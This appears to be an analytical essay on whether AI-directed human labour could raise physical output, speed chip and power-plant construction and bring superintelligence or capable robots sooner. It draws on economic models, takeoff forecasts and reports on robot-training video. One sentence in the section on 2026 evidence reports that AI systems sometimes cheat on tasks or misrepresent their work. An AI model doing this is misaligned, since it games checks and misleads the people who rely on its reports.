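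Even if AI began directing everyone perfectly on the first day, a rough calculation suggests that output would take about five years to reach ten times its old level if half of it went into investment, and about eighteen years if a fifth did. For comparison, gross private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP, according to Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The calculation assumes that machines and buildings are worth two and a half years of output at the start and that 6% of them wear out each year. It is an inference rather than a published forecast, and it ignores construction delays.

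That part of the series also models how quickly an economy could expand if robots and AI did all the work. Even with full reinvestment, energy production could not double in the first two years, and with realistic construction times doubling would take about four years. Even with plentiful labour, growth is limited because the economy makes too few of the things needed to build more factories and power stations. Converting existing buildings and machinery would save a few months at most, because most are still in use and many of the buildings are houses, which are poorly suited to heavy industry.

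An economy that relied on human workers would have less labour than the robot economy in this model and would need the same power stations. It could expand faster only by finding better production methods, which the model leaves out. Energy would expand slowly, but machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States currently makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Directed workers might therefore raise output tenfold in a few industries long before they did so across the whole physical economy.

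### Why the gain stops

Once almost everyone willing to do manual work is doing it at close to the limit of human ability, better instructions can add little to output. It can still grow as firms add machines and engineers invent better ones, but each new machine helps less if there is nobody to operate it.

Binder argues that the supply of workers has always been the main limit on physical production, because however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". This helps explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Directed human labour would provide a one-time gain, whereas a workforce of robots that built more robots would be about a thousand times larger after ten doublings.

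Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, describe a similar limit for the whole economy. AI can expand at the speed of computing, but physical capital and human labour cannot. In Penn Today's *How might AI shape future work wages jobs*, Marinescu says that if physical inputs are fixed and AI cannot replace them, growth in wages and output reaches "a strict plateau". Growth would continue if AI could fully substitute for physical inputs, but Kording thinks the two are "not very substitutable".

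The same thing happens in the calculation with fixed machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of labour would raise output by a factor of only 2.5, not counting any gain in efficiency.

This ceiling can rise as machines take over more tasks, because directed labour can then support a larger economy. Binder points out that if people were needed for only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. Shulman's argument about hands follows the same reasoning: if people are needed for a tenth of the work, output can grow tenfold. In reply to a comment, one of the two people who made the tenfold estimate also accepted that a superintelligence might spend years finding new ways to organise companies, and that these might eventually raise output more than a hundredfold.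 That would make "one-time gain" a misleading name for the phase, but it is speculation about organisations nobody has designed.

### Three years or twelve

A tenfold rise in output is about 3.3 doublings. If the rise were spread evenly over three years, output would double every 11 months. That is too fast for Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which requires a complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. Over twelve years, output would double every 3.6 years, and the rise would count as slow.

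Whether the phase is itself a rapid industrial takeoff or a gradual period before one depends on both the size and the speed of the gain. At a steady growth rate, the phase counts as rapid only if output doubles in less than a year. A tenfold gain would therefore have to take less than 3.3 years, a 4.4-fold gain less than 2.1 years and a 2.6-fold gain less than 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar think companies could in principle introduce directed labour quite quickly, because it needs better AI rather than new robots, but they expect the pace to depend partly on regulation and how well people can adapt. The first improvements, such as better scheduling and fewer mistakes, could come within months of a company adopting a good system. Later improvements would depend on new machinery. Growth might therefore be fastest at the start, and output could double in the first year even if the full tenfold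 rise took ten years.

A tenfold rise in physical output in three years seems unlikely. It would require the threefold management factor to be about right, nearly everyone to accept AI direction almost at once, and new machinery to arrive faster than it does in the transition model, even when the modelled economy is full of robots. A smaller gain over several years is more plausible, and it would pass Christiano's test. A government could shorten the period by investing on a wartime scale, but it would still have to wait for power stations to be built.

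If the phase lasted longer than about thirteen years, each doubling of output would take more than four years, even with a tenfold gain. Directed labour alone would then produce neither kind of takeoff, and the result of the test would depend on how quickly robots took over the work afterwards.

### Would AI need the hands at all?

Some commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's work doubt that a stage of AI-directed human labour is necessary. One asked why an AI would go through the clumsy process of teaching people when it could take over an old factory and adapt existing machines and drones. The commenter argued that people need muscle memory as well as instructions to become good at a physical task, and that muscle memory would be hard to build if a superintelligence kept changing the process. An AI controlling machinery, in the commenter's view, could practise in a simulation instead.

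This is a good objection for factories that are already heavily automated. Shulman also expects AI to use existing robots and remotely controlled equipment early on. But robots are still scarce, and an old car plant contains few machines that could rewire a house or replace a pump in a flooded basement. The muscle-memory problem is also smaller for jobs that require many different simple movements than for welding.

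Another commenter suggested that companies might build large numbers of robots before AI is capable enough to run them. Makers of self-driving cars and drones have sometimes been in this position, with vehicles ready before the software was good enough to drive them. If general-purpose robots were already plentiful, a capable AI could start using them immediately and would need human labour only briefly.

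Others think a superintelligence would skip both people and ordinary robots by designing nanotechnology in a laboratory. One researcher behind the tenfold estimate gave this some chance of happening, but the estimate assumes plentiful AI labour that only matches the best human experts. An AI at that level would still have to test its designs, and somebody would have to build the equipment.

The stages could also overlap. A company might open a fully automated factory on a new site while directed workers kept an older one running. In that case, people would matter most in repair, construction and the adaptation of old buildings, where each job differs from the last and a machine designed for one site may be useless at the next.

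## Would it bring superintelligence sooner by building chips, power plants and laboratories faster?

Directed workers could bring superintelligence sooner if AI coaching helped them finish chip factories (fabs), power stations and data centres earlier than ordinary crews would. AI developers would then have more working chips, and they would speed up research by using many of them for it. All of this would have to happen before AI became superintelligent without the extra chips.

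Chips provide the computing power, or compute, for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between compute for training new models, testing new methods and running the AI systems that do the research. A shortage of compute for any of these could slow progress, and so could a shortage of human researchers if AI can do only part of the work.

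### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI researchers on the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which train and run better AI. Each new design has to pass through a fab, so this loop turns more slowly.
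- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs, chipmaking machines and power stations, which yield more chips. This is the slowest loop because it waits for construction.

AI-directed labour would mainly speed up chip production, with people doing work that robots would otherwise do. It might also help chip technology advance a little, since someone has to run test batches and adjust machines. It would affect software only by supplying more chips, so its effect on the date of superintelligence depends on how much software can improve without more chips.

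In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect software to matter most in the near term, partly because better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### Does better software keep producing better software?

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so the next doubling of efficiency needs more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

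Economists summarise this contest with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

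Chan and colleagues also work out how quickly progress could accelerate, using a standard growth equation:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here A is software efficiency, λ is how much extra researchers speed up the work, β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ/β. The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

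The 17-month figure depends on λ being 1.40, which is doubtful. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, although some of them would surely duplicate each other's work. With r unchanged, the same equation gives 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. These recalculations are not Chan and colleagues' own, but they show that takeoff could be slow enough for new fabs to matter even if r is above 1.

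There also has to be enough room left for software to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over AI research. At the recent rate of growth in effective training compute, about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. Even six years' worth would be a large advance on AI that could already do all AI research, but nobody has measured the limit.

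The estimates of r also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have needed the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) discusses other advances that help only at large scale, although the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows that developers with limited chips can still make progress. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training. Including these would raise r.

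### Can a shortage of chips stop the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Software progress can continue on a fixed stock of chips if good thinking can make up for fewer tests. But if every useful idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated how strongly the companies shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. This gives the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If it is above 1, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage would eventually hold them back.

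The main version of the estimate gave an elasticity of 2.58, which leaves a software-only explosion possible. The other version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its biggest models, and each of these needs more computing power as the models grow. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

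Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the pessimistic version is based entirely on that number. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

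Takeoff might be rapid even if compute is a bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of about 0.83, at which a shortage of either slows progress. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so a decade of progress would take four months. This maximum speedup falls steeply as the elasticity drops. If compute and researchers carry equal weight in the formula, which roughly reproduces Davidson's figure, the maximum is fourfold at an elasticity of two thirds and twofold at a half. Economists who agree that compute is a bottleneck could therefore disagree about whether takeoff would be rapid.

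One argument against the very low values is that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously, and a strong bottleneck should have stopped progress along the way. This is a good reply to the simple version of the model, but it is weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms would ease the compute shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a lab can repeat last year's experiment with about a sixth of the compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the value of research compute and training compute equally,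 so a lab with a fixed set of chips still can't run more experiments at the full size of its next model.

Whether faster construction would bring superintelligence sooner depends largely on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Developers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might get better at this. But some discoveries may show their value only in the largest runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right.

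Forecasts that assume an answer to this question do not help much here. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that their forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* rules out a software-only takeoff from the start, because of how it links algorithmic progress to spending on compute.

### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's research provides the best recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining company data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to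 AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. When they included models from other companies, the estimate was 1.4.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be strong evidence for the software loop if outsiders could check the reasoning, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

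When research speeds up at a company whose supply of chips is growing, we also learn little about what would happen if the supply stopped growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

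Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double the pace with no extra compute, a company would need about 3.5 times as much research labour. If it also doubled its compute, twice the labour would be enough. On these numbers, more chips would speed up research, but it could continue without them.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, could do that many operations in about a month. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum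 LessWrong, points out that because the claim covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more.

If modest training runs can advance the frontier, developers may not need a new generation of fabs to reach much stronger AI. But the size of a final training run does not include the compute used in the experiments that led to it, and Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Modest training runs could advance the frontier even if compute is that important, provided developers find their best algorithms by running many experiments.

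AI is also still weak at some of the research it would have to take over. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and people still have to step in where they fail. Systems that do well on benchmarks also don't always make real work more productive.

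This is compatible with METR's findings, because AI can make human researchers much faster at well-defined tasks while it still depends on them for the tasks it fails. If some of those tasks stay out of its reach, a shortage of human researchers could limit the software loop before chips do, in which case a new fab would not help much. Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

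### Eighteen months against a chip factory

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that a full-speed takeoff would take 1.5 years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes this takeoff as starting with AI that fully automates software engineering and ending with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That end point is slightly short of superintelligence, but close enough to compare the estimate with construction times.

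Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories (fabs), has estimated that they usually take about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. After a fab opens, its first chips take roughly three months to make and package.

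A Taiwanese fab begun on the first day of takeoff would therefore deliver chips in about month 22, four months after the takeoff ended. An American one would deliver in about month 41. If AI direction halved the Taiwanese construction time, the first chips would arrive in month 13, when most of the takeoff would already be over.

The table gives estimates, based on Gan's numerical scenario, of how long takeoff would last with different supplies of compute. In that scenario, compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as AI at the start on the same chips. Only the 18-month figure is from Gan. The others come from changing the compute supply in the same equations.

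| Supply of research compute | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| Doubles every three months | 13 months |
| Stays fixed | 32 months |
| Stays fixed until month 22, then doubles once | 29 months |
| Stays fixed until month 22, then quadruples once | 27 months |

Compute matters a good deal, since freezing its supply adds 14 months to takeoff, but new fabs come too late to speed takeoff up much. Even if building fabs in half the time they take in Taiwan allowed the supply to double suddenly in month 13, on top of its normal growth, takeoff would end only about six weeks sooner. That assumption is generous, because a new fab increases production gradually and would have to add as much compute as all the chips already in use provide.

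Gan fitted the scenario to forecasters' judgements, so the figures illustrate the timing problem and don't predict a date. Gan also assumes that research never hits a hard limit on compute.

Directed labour would be more likely to matter on projects that are nearly finished. If a fab were due to open in six months, a crew that halved the remaining construction time would bring its chips forward by three months. Data centres are quicker to build than fabs. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a converted factory in Memphis in 122 days. If finished chips were sitting in warehouses because there were too few electricians to install them, directed workers could put them to use within a short takeoff, but extra electricians would make little difference if the project was waiting for a gas turbine or a grid connection.

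The phase could also begin before software engineering was fully automated, which would give construction a head start, though probably a short one. AI systems that coach physical work are still mostly prototypes, while Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which AI plausibly comes close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. On that timetable, even a Taiwanese fab started today would open too late to bring superintelligence sooner.

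Building chips and power plants faster would matter more if the software loop stalled. Suppose AI can do most research, but each further advance needs larger experiments, and superintelligence requires ten times as much compute as developers have. If compute doubles every six months, getting there would take 20 months. If directed labour shortened the doubling time to four and a half months, it would take 15. If compute doubled only every two years, the wait would be nearly seven years, and the same proportional improvement would save about 20 months.

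A stall would also make a teleoperated-human phase more likely. AI would be good enough to plan construction and guide workers, but too weak to design excellent robots quickly, and there would be years to organise the work. Chip companies could afford to pay well for directed labour, since chips would be the bottleneck. So large-scale directed labour is most likely in the same circumstances in which it could affect when superintelligence arrives.

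### Knowledge that is not written down

More construction workers would not be enough if the difficult part of chipmaking is knowing how to run the fab. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan have knowledge, much of it tacit, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

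Lee doubts that automating fab workers would raise output much. He expects that machines already do most of the routine work. The remaining workers fix problems, and the difficulty of passing on what they know may be the main obstacle to making more chips in the United States.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI on the tacit knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese fab worker's job would be profitable. Alternatively, she says, AI could become generally capable enough to work it out by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from trial and error. She also argues that the incentive is more to build new fabs than to run existing ones faster. AI companies are already straining TSMC's capacity, and she expects strong economic pressure to expand it. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable.

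A teleoperated-human phase is easier than Lee's thought experiment in one respect, because the experts are still there. AI could watch them work and ask them questions, then coach newcomers at another site. APEX, the cleanroom headset system, similarly learned from recordings of experts and guided novices through the same steps, but it covered only a few procedures on small devices. A leading-edge fab runs wafers through hundreds of steps, and a mistake may not show up until weeks later, when nobody remembers what a worker did differently.

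That delay is a problem for Cotra's trial-and-error route. If each trial takes three months, an AI that runs one at a time gets six attempts in an 18-month takeoff. It could learn far more by running many variations at once and inspecting wafers partway through, but the experiments would use fab time that could otherwise produce chips. TSMC might also refuse to let an AI company record its engineers, since their knowledge is much of what its customers pay for.

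Directed labour could probably help more with constructing a chip factory than with getting good chips out of it. If coaching gave American crews all the advantages of experienced Taiwanese ones, it might cut construction time from 38 months to as little as 19, but part of that gap comes from permits and working hours, which coaching would not change. Chipmakers would also need more of the specialised machines used inside the factory. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and it depends on suppliers with hard-won knowledge of their own.

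### Experiments outside the computer

Some people doubt that AI research alone can produce superintelligence, however many chips it has. They argue that ability in a field comes from practice in that field. On this view, an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at its own tests, and might look close to superintelligence while remaining a poor doctor or factory manager. It would need to act in the world and find out whether its decisions worked.

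This argument has some merit. Chan and colleagues note that AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and coding partly because a computer can check the answers, and that AI research offers similarly quick feedback. Biology might have to rely on slower and more expensive evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects less explosive progress in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics or computer science.

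The doubt applies more strongly to superintelligence, which covers every cognitive task, than to AI that is superhuman only at AI research. The narrower AI could come first and then find ways to learn other fields from less experience. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* argues that very intelligent AI could use scarce physical labour optimally and fill some of the gaps with simulations. But a simulation of a poorly understood disease would leave out whatever the people or machines that wrote it didn't know, so some real experiments would still be necessary.

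Directed workers could run those experiments. An AI system might design a thousand variations of a test and guide people with little training through them in rented laboratories, which would avoid the long wait for a fab. This guidance would help most where the shortage is of skilled workers, as in preparing samples or looking after unfamiliar equipment.

AI-directed labour would help much less where the delay comes from the thing under study. Cells take days to grow, and testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years with any number of technicians. More workers can run more experiments at once, but AI may need the result of one before it can choose the next. The large biology trial with 2025 chatbots also suggests that good written advice does not automatically turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

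Directing ordinary work would give AI experience that training on mathematics and code provides little of. An AI managing a building project could compare what it expected with what happened when deliveries were late, the weather was bad or people misunderstood an instruction. If a lack of such experience is what keeps strong AI from becoming superintelligent, even the first projects could bring superintelligence sooner, long before directed labour produced any extra chips. The extra experience would change little if AI can acquire good judgement from existing records and a modest amount of practice.

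## Would directing people bring capable robots sooner or put them off?

A period of AI-directed human labour would last until robots could do most physical work more cheaply than people. Directing people could speed up that change, because robots can learn from recordings made by workers wearing cameras, and because people would have to build the first robot factories. It could also delay the change, because a company with inexpensive, well-coached staff has less reason to buy robots. In rich countries robots would probably come sooner, since a robot that worked well would pay for itself within weeks. Where wages are very low, people could keep their jobs for years after good robots went on sale.

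### Filming people at work

Robot developers already buy first-person video of ordinary work. Yi's (2026) report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a seamstress whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a head-mounted camera while she sews. Almost everyone in the factory now wears one.

The trade has developed in about a year. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years with help from up to 600,000 people. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film household chores and has received 37.5 million clips. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai collected more than 1 million hours in the first month of a trial and aims for 10 million by March 2027. These totals come from the companies.

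The people in the videos earn little. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes an Indian housewife who makes just over two dollars for each hour she films at home. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a packer at a textile factory in Karur, India, who earns $90 a month and had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid for taking part. Skilled trades are harder to film, and one AI lab, HUMXN, offers homeowners free plumbing and electrical work if they let it record the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

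Yi found that an hour of this video sells for 100 to 300 yuan in China, compared with 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of a person operating a robot by remote control. Buyers reject some of the footage and sellers have to clean and label the rest, which reduces the profit. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) put the cost of preparing footage at 500 to 700 yuan an hour. If that is right, video that sells for 100 to 300 yuan must be only lightly processed. The buyers include robot companies and, according to Memories.ai, three of the five leading AI labs.

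A teleoperated-human phase would produce far more video than this. If a million directed workers each wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 2 billion hours, or 200 times JD's target. The recordings might also be easier to use. Rick Zhuang, who works on NVIDIA's models of the physical world, told Shao that labels are hard to get right when a hand is partly hidden or one action runs into the next. An AI system that directs a worker already has a record of the intended step, the correction it gave and perhaps whether the result passed inspection. It is unclear how much that record would help a robot learn.

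### What robots learn from the video

Training on video of people clearly improves robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a robot with human-like hands five fiddly tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The robot's AI model was trained first on video of people, then on a small number of robot demonstrations of each task. The robot's average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours. The score gives credit for partly finished tasks, so 0.71 is not a 71% success rate.

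Video of people may even be better than recordings of robots for the early part of training. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video with one trained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both models then received the same final training on a real robot's movements. On 25 tasks left out of that final training, the model trained on human video predicted the correct movements with about 20% less error. Adding more human video kept helping on these tasks, while adding more robot recordings barely helped.

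Ma and colleagues think variety explains the difference. People work in kitchens, workshops and gardens, while most robot recordings come from a few laboratories. Robot arms are also slow, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate action sequences and 100 hours of robot recordings only about 8,000. But the 20% figure is for prediction errors. In tests on real tasks, the team compared the model trained on human video with only one other, which had skipped this stage of training. With unfamiliar objects, the model trained on human video succeeded 90% of the time and the other never succeeded.

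NVIDIA has since used much more video. Its GR00T 2 model, released in November 2026, learned from about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely. Yi (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with all of it. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA blog post, Docca (2026) reports that the model succeeded 71% of the time on 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five, which amount to less than three minutes of data. If new tasks really are that quick to teach, a robot could learn a job from a worker in a few minutes. However, these are NVIDIA's own tests, and a factory would want far fewer failures than one in twenty.

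Each extra hour of human video improves a robot model less as the total grows. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model's success rate on one benchmark was 69.5% without human video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, it rose by about 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the next gain of that size would take 90,000 more hours, and the one after it 900,000. Directed labour could supply that much video, while paying volunteers to film in their kitchens might not.

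More hours of video also add little if they all show the same thing. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher in Hong Kong, told Yi that repeating one video 100,000 times adds almost no useful information. Footage of a million people sewing the same seam would have a similar problem. And a camera does not record how hard the seamstress presses on the cloth or what she feels through her fingertips. An employer that already gave its workers headsets could add gloves with sensors, but the gloves would have to measure force as well as movement.

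Robots also have to turn what they learn from human bodies into movements of their own. The best results in *EgoScale* came after further training on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras and similar tasks. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, asks how much of the improvement depended on the robot's human-like hand, and whether the method would work as well for hands of a very different shape. *EgoScale* also found large gains on a robot with three-fingered hands, which is encouraging, but that is only one other design.

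None of this needs an AI to direct anyone. The seamstress and the packer were doing their usual jobs, and developers may have much of the useful footage before a teleoperated-human phase begins. Directed labour would add volume, variety and better labels to a process already under way, so it would be only partly responsible for the robots that result.

### From directed workers to robots

A company that had organised its work around AI instructions might find it easy to replace people with robots later. The robot-control model GR00T 2 can follow instructions from a separate reasoning model, which plans the job and checks the result while GR00T 2 makes the movements. A worker directed by AI would have the same role as GR00T 2, so the company could hand jobs over to robots one at a time and keep the rest of the system, although robots might need different tools or more space.

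General AI models can also control robots. Yi reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds per decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. These results support Cotra's view that the AI that controls robots is improving quickly, and suggest that an AI able to direct people through a varied day's work would be close to being able to direct robots too.

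People would still have to build the machines. Shulman expects companies to convert car plants, and Binder notes that a humanoid robot uses broadly the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. He thinks a robot should cost tens of thousands of dollars if made at the car industry's volumes. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus.

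In her discussion with Lee, Cotra put current production at only thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take ten years to reach 10 million. Binder models a much faster build-up, in which the economy goes from making almost no robots to making tens of millions within a few years. Production would have to double about every five months to go from 10,000 to 10 million in four years.

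In Binder's account, investors compete for construction workers and machinery as soon as AI can run automated factories, so AI-coached beginners who can wire a building or install a conveyor would be valuable. They would do less to relieve the shortage of machine tools, which have to be manufactured first. The podcast introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes "a rush to build billions" of robots once AI can control them well. Such a rush would employ every available worker to build the robots that would replace them.

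### Why buy a robot if people are cheap?

By Binder's simple calculation, a robot that costs $30,000, runs day and night and does the work of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The packer in Karur earns $90 a month working from about 9 to 6, six days a week, which comes to roughly 40 cents an hour. At that wage, the same robot would take about 75,000 hours, or more than eight years, to pay for itself.

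The table also covers the case where AI coaching doubles a worker's output at the same wage. Only the six-week figure is Binder's. All the figures leave out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI.

| Worker the robot replaces | Time to recover $30,000 | If coaching doubles the worker's output |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $30 an hour | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Packer in Karur, about 40 cents an hour | 9 years | 18 years |

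Coaching makes the robot a worse purchase in both places, but an American factory owner would almost certainly still buy one that paid for itself in twelve weeks. In Karur, a robot might wear out before it paid for itself. Even without coaching, the $13,500 robot would take about four years to earn back its price there, if it could do the job.

Wages might not stay the same, though. If coached workers produced twice as much, employers would have a reason to compete for them, and if wages doubled too, the robot would again pay for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work could rise during the phase, but they are less sure if many office workers move into manual jobs. They expect demand for robots to come once people are working about as efficiently as they can and customers still want more.

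If a factory can sell a recording of an hour's packing for more than it pays the packer, the sale makes it cheaper to keep employing her, but the recording also helps to train the robot that could replace her. This saving probably wouldn't last, since Yi expects fiercer price competition for ordinary footage as more companies film the same tasks.

### What farmers did when workers left

Better historical evidence comes from the opposite situation, in which workers suddenly became scarce. The bracero programme brought Mexican men to American farms for seasonal work until the US government ended it in December 1964, shutting out almost half a million workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied the effects by comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

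The government had hoped that American farm workers would benefit, but wages and employment did not measurably improve in the states that lost the most braceros compared with the others. Farmers instead bought machines where suitable ones existed. Mechanical harvesters picked almost none of California's canning tomatoes in the early 1960s and nearly all of them by the end of the decade. Farmers grew less of the crops that had no good machine, such as asparagus and strawberries.

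*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) examines the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties. Many never came back. Over the following decades, landowners in those counties moved further towards mechanised, capital-intensive farming than landowners in similar nearby counties that had stayed dry. Landowners had tried to stop their workers from leaving, because their way of farming relied on cheap labour.

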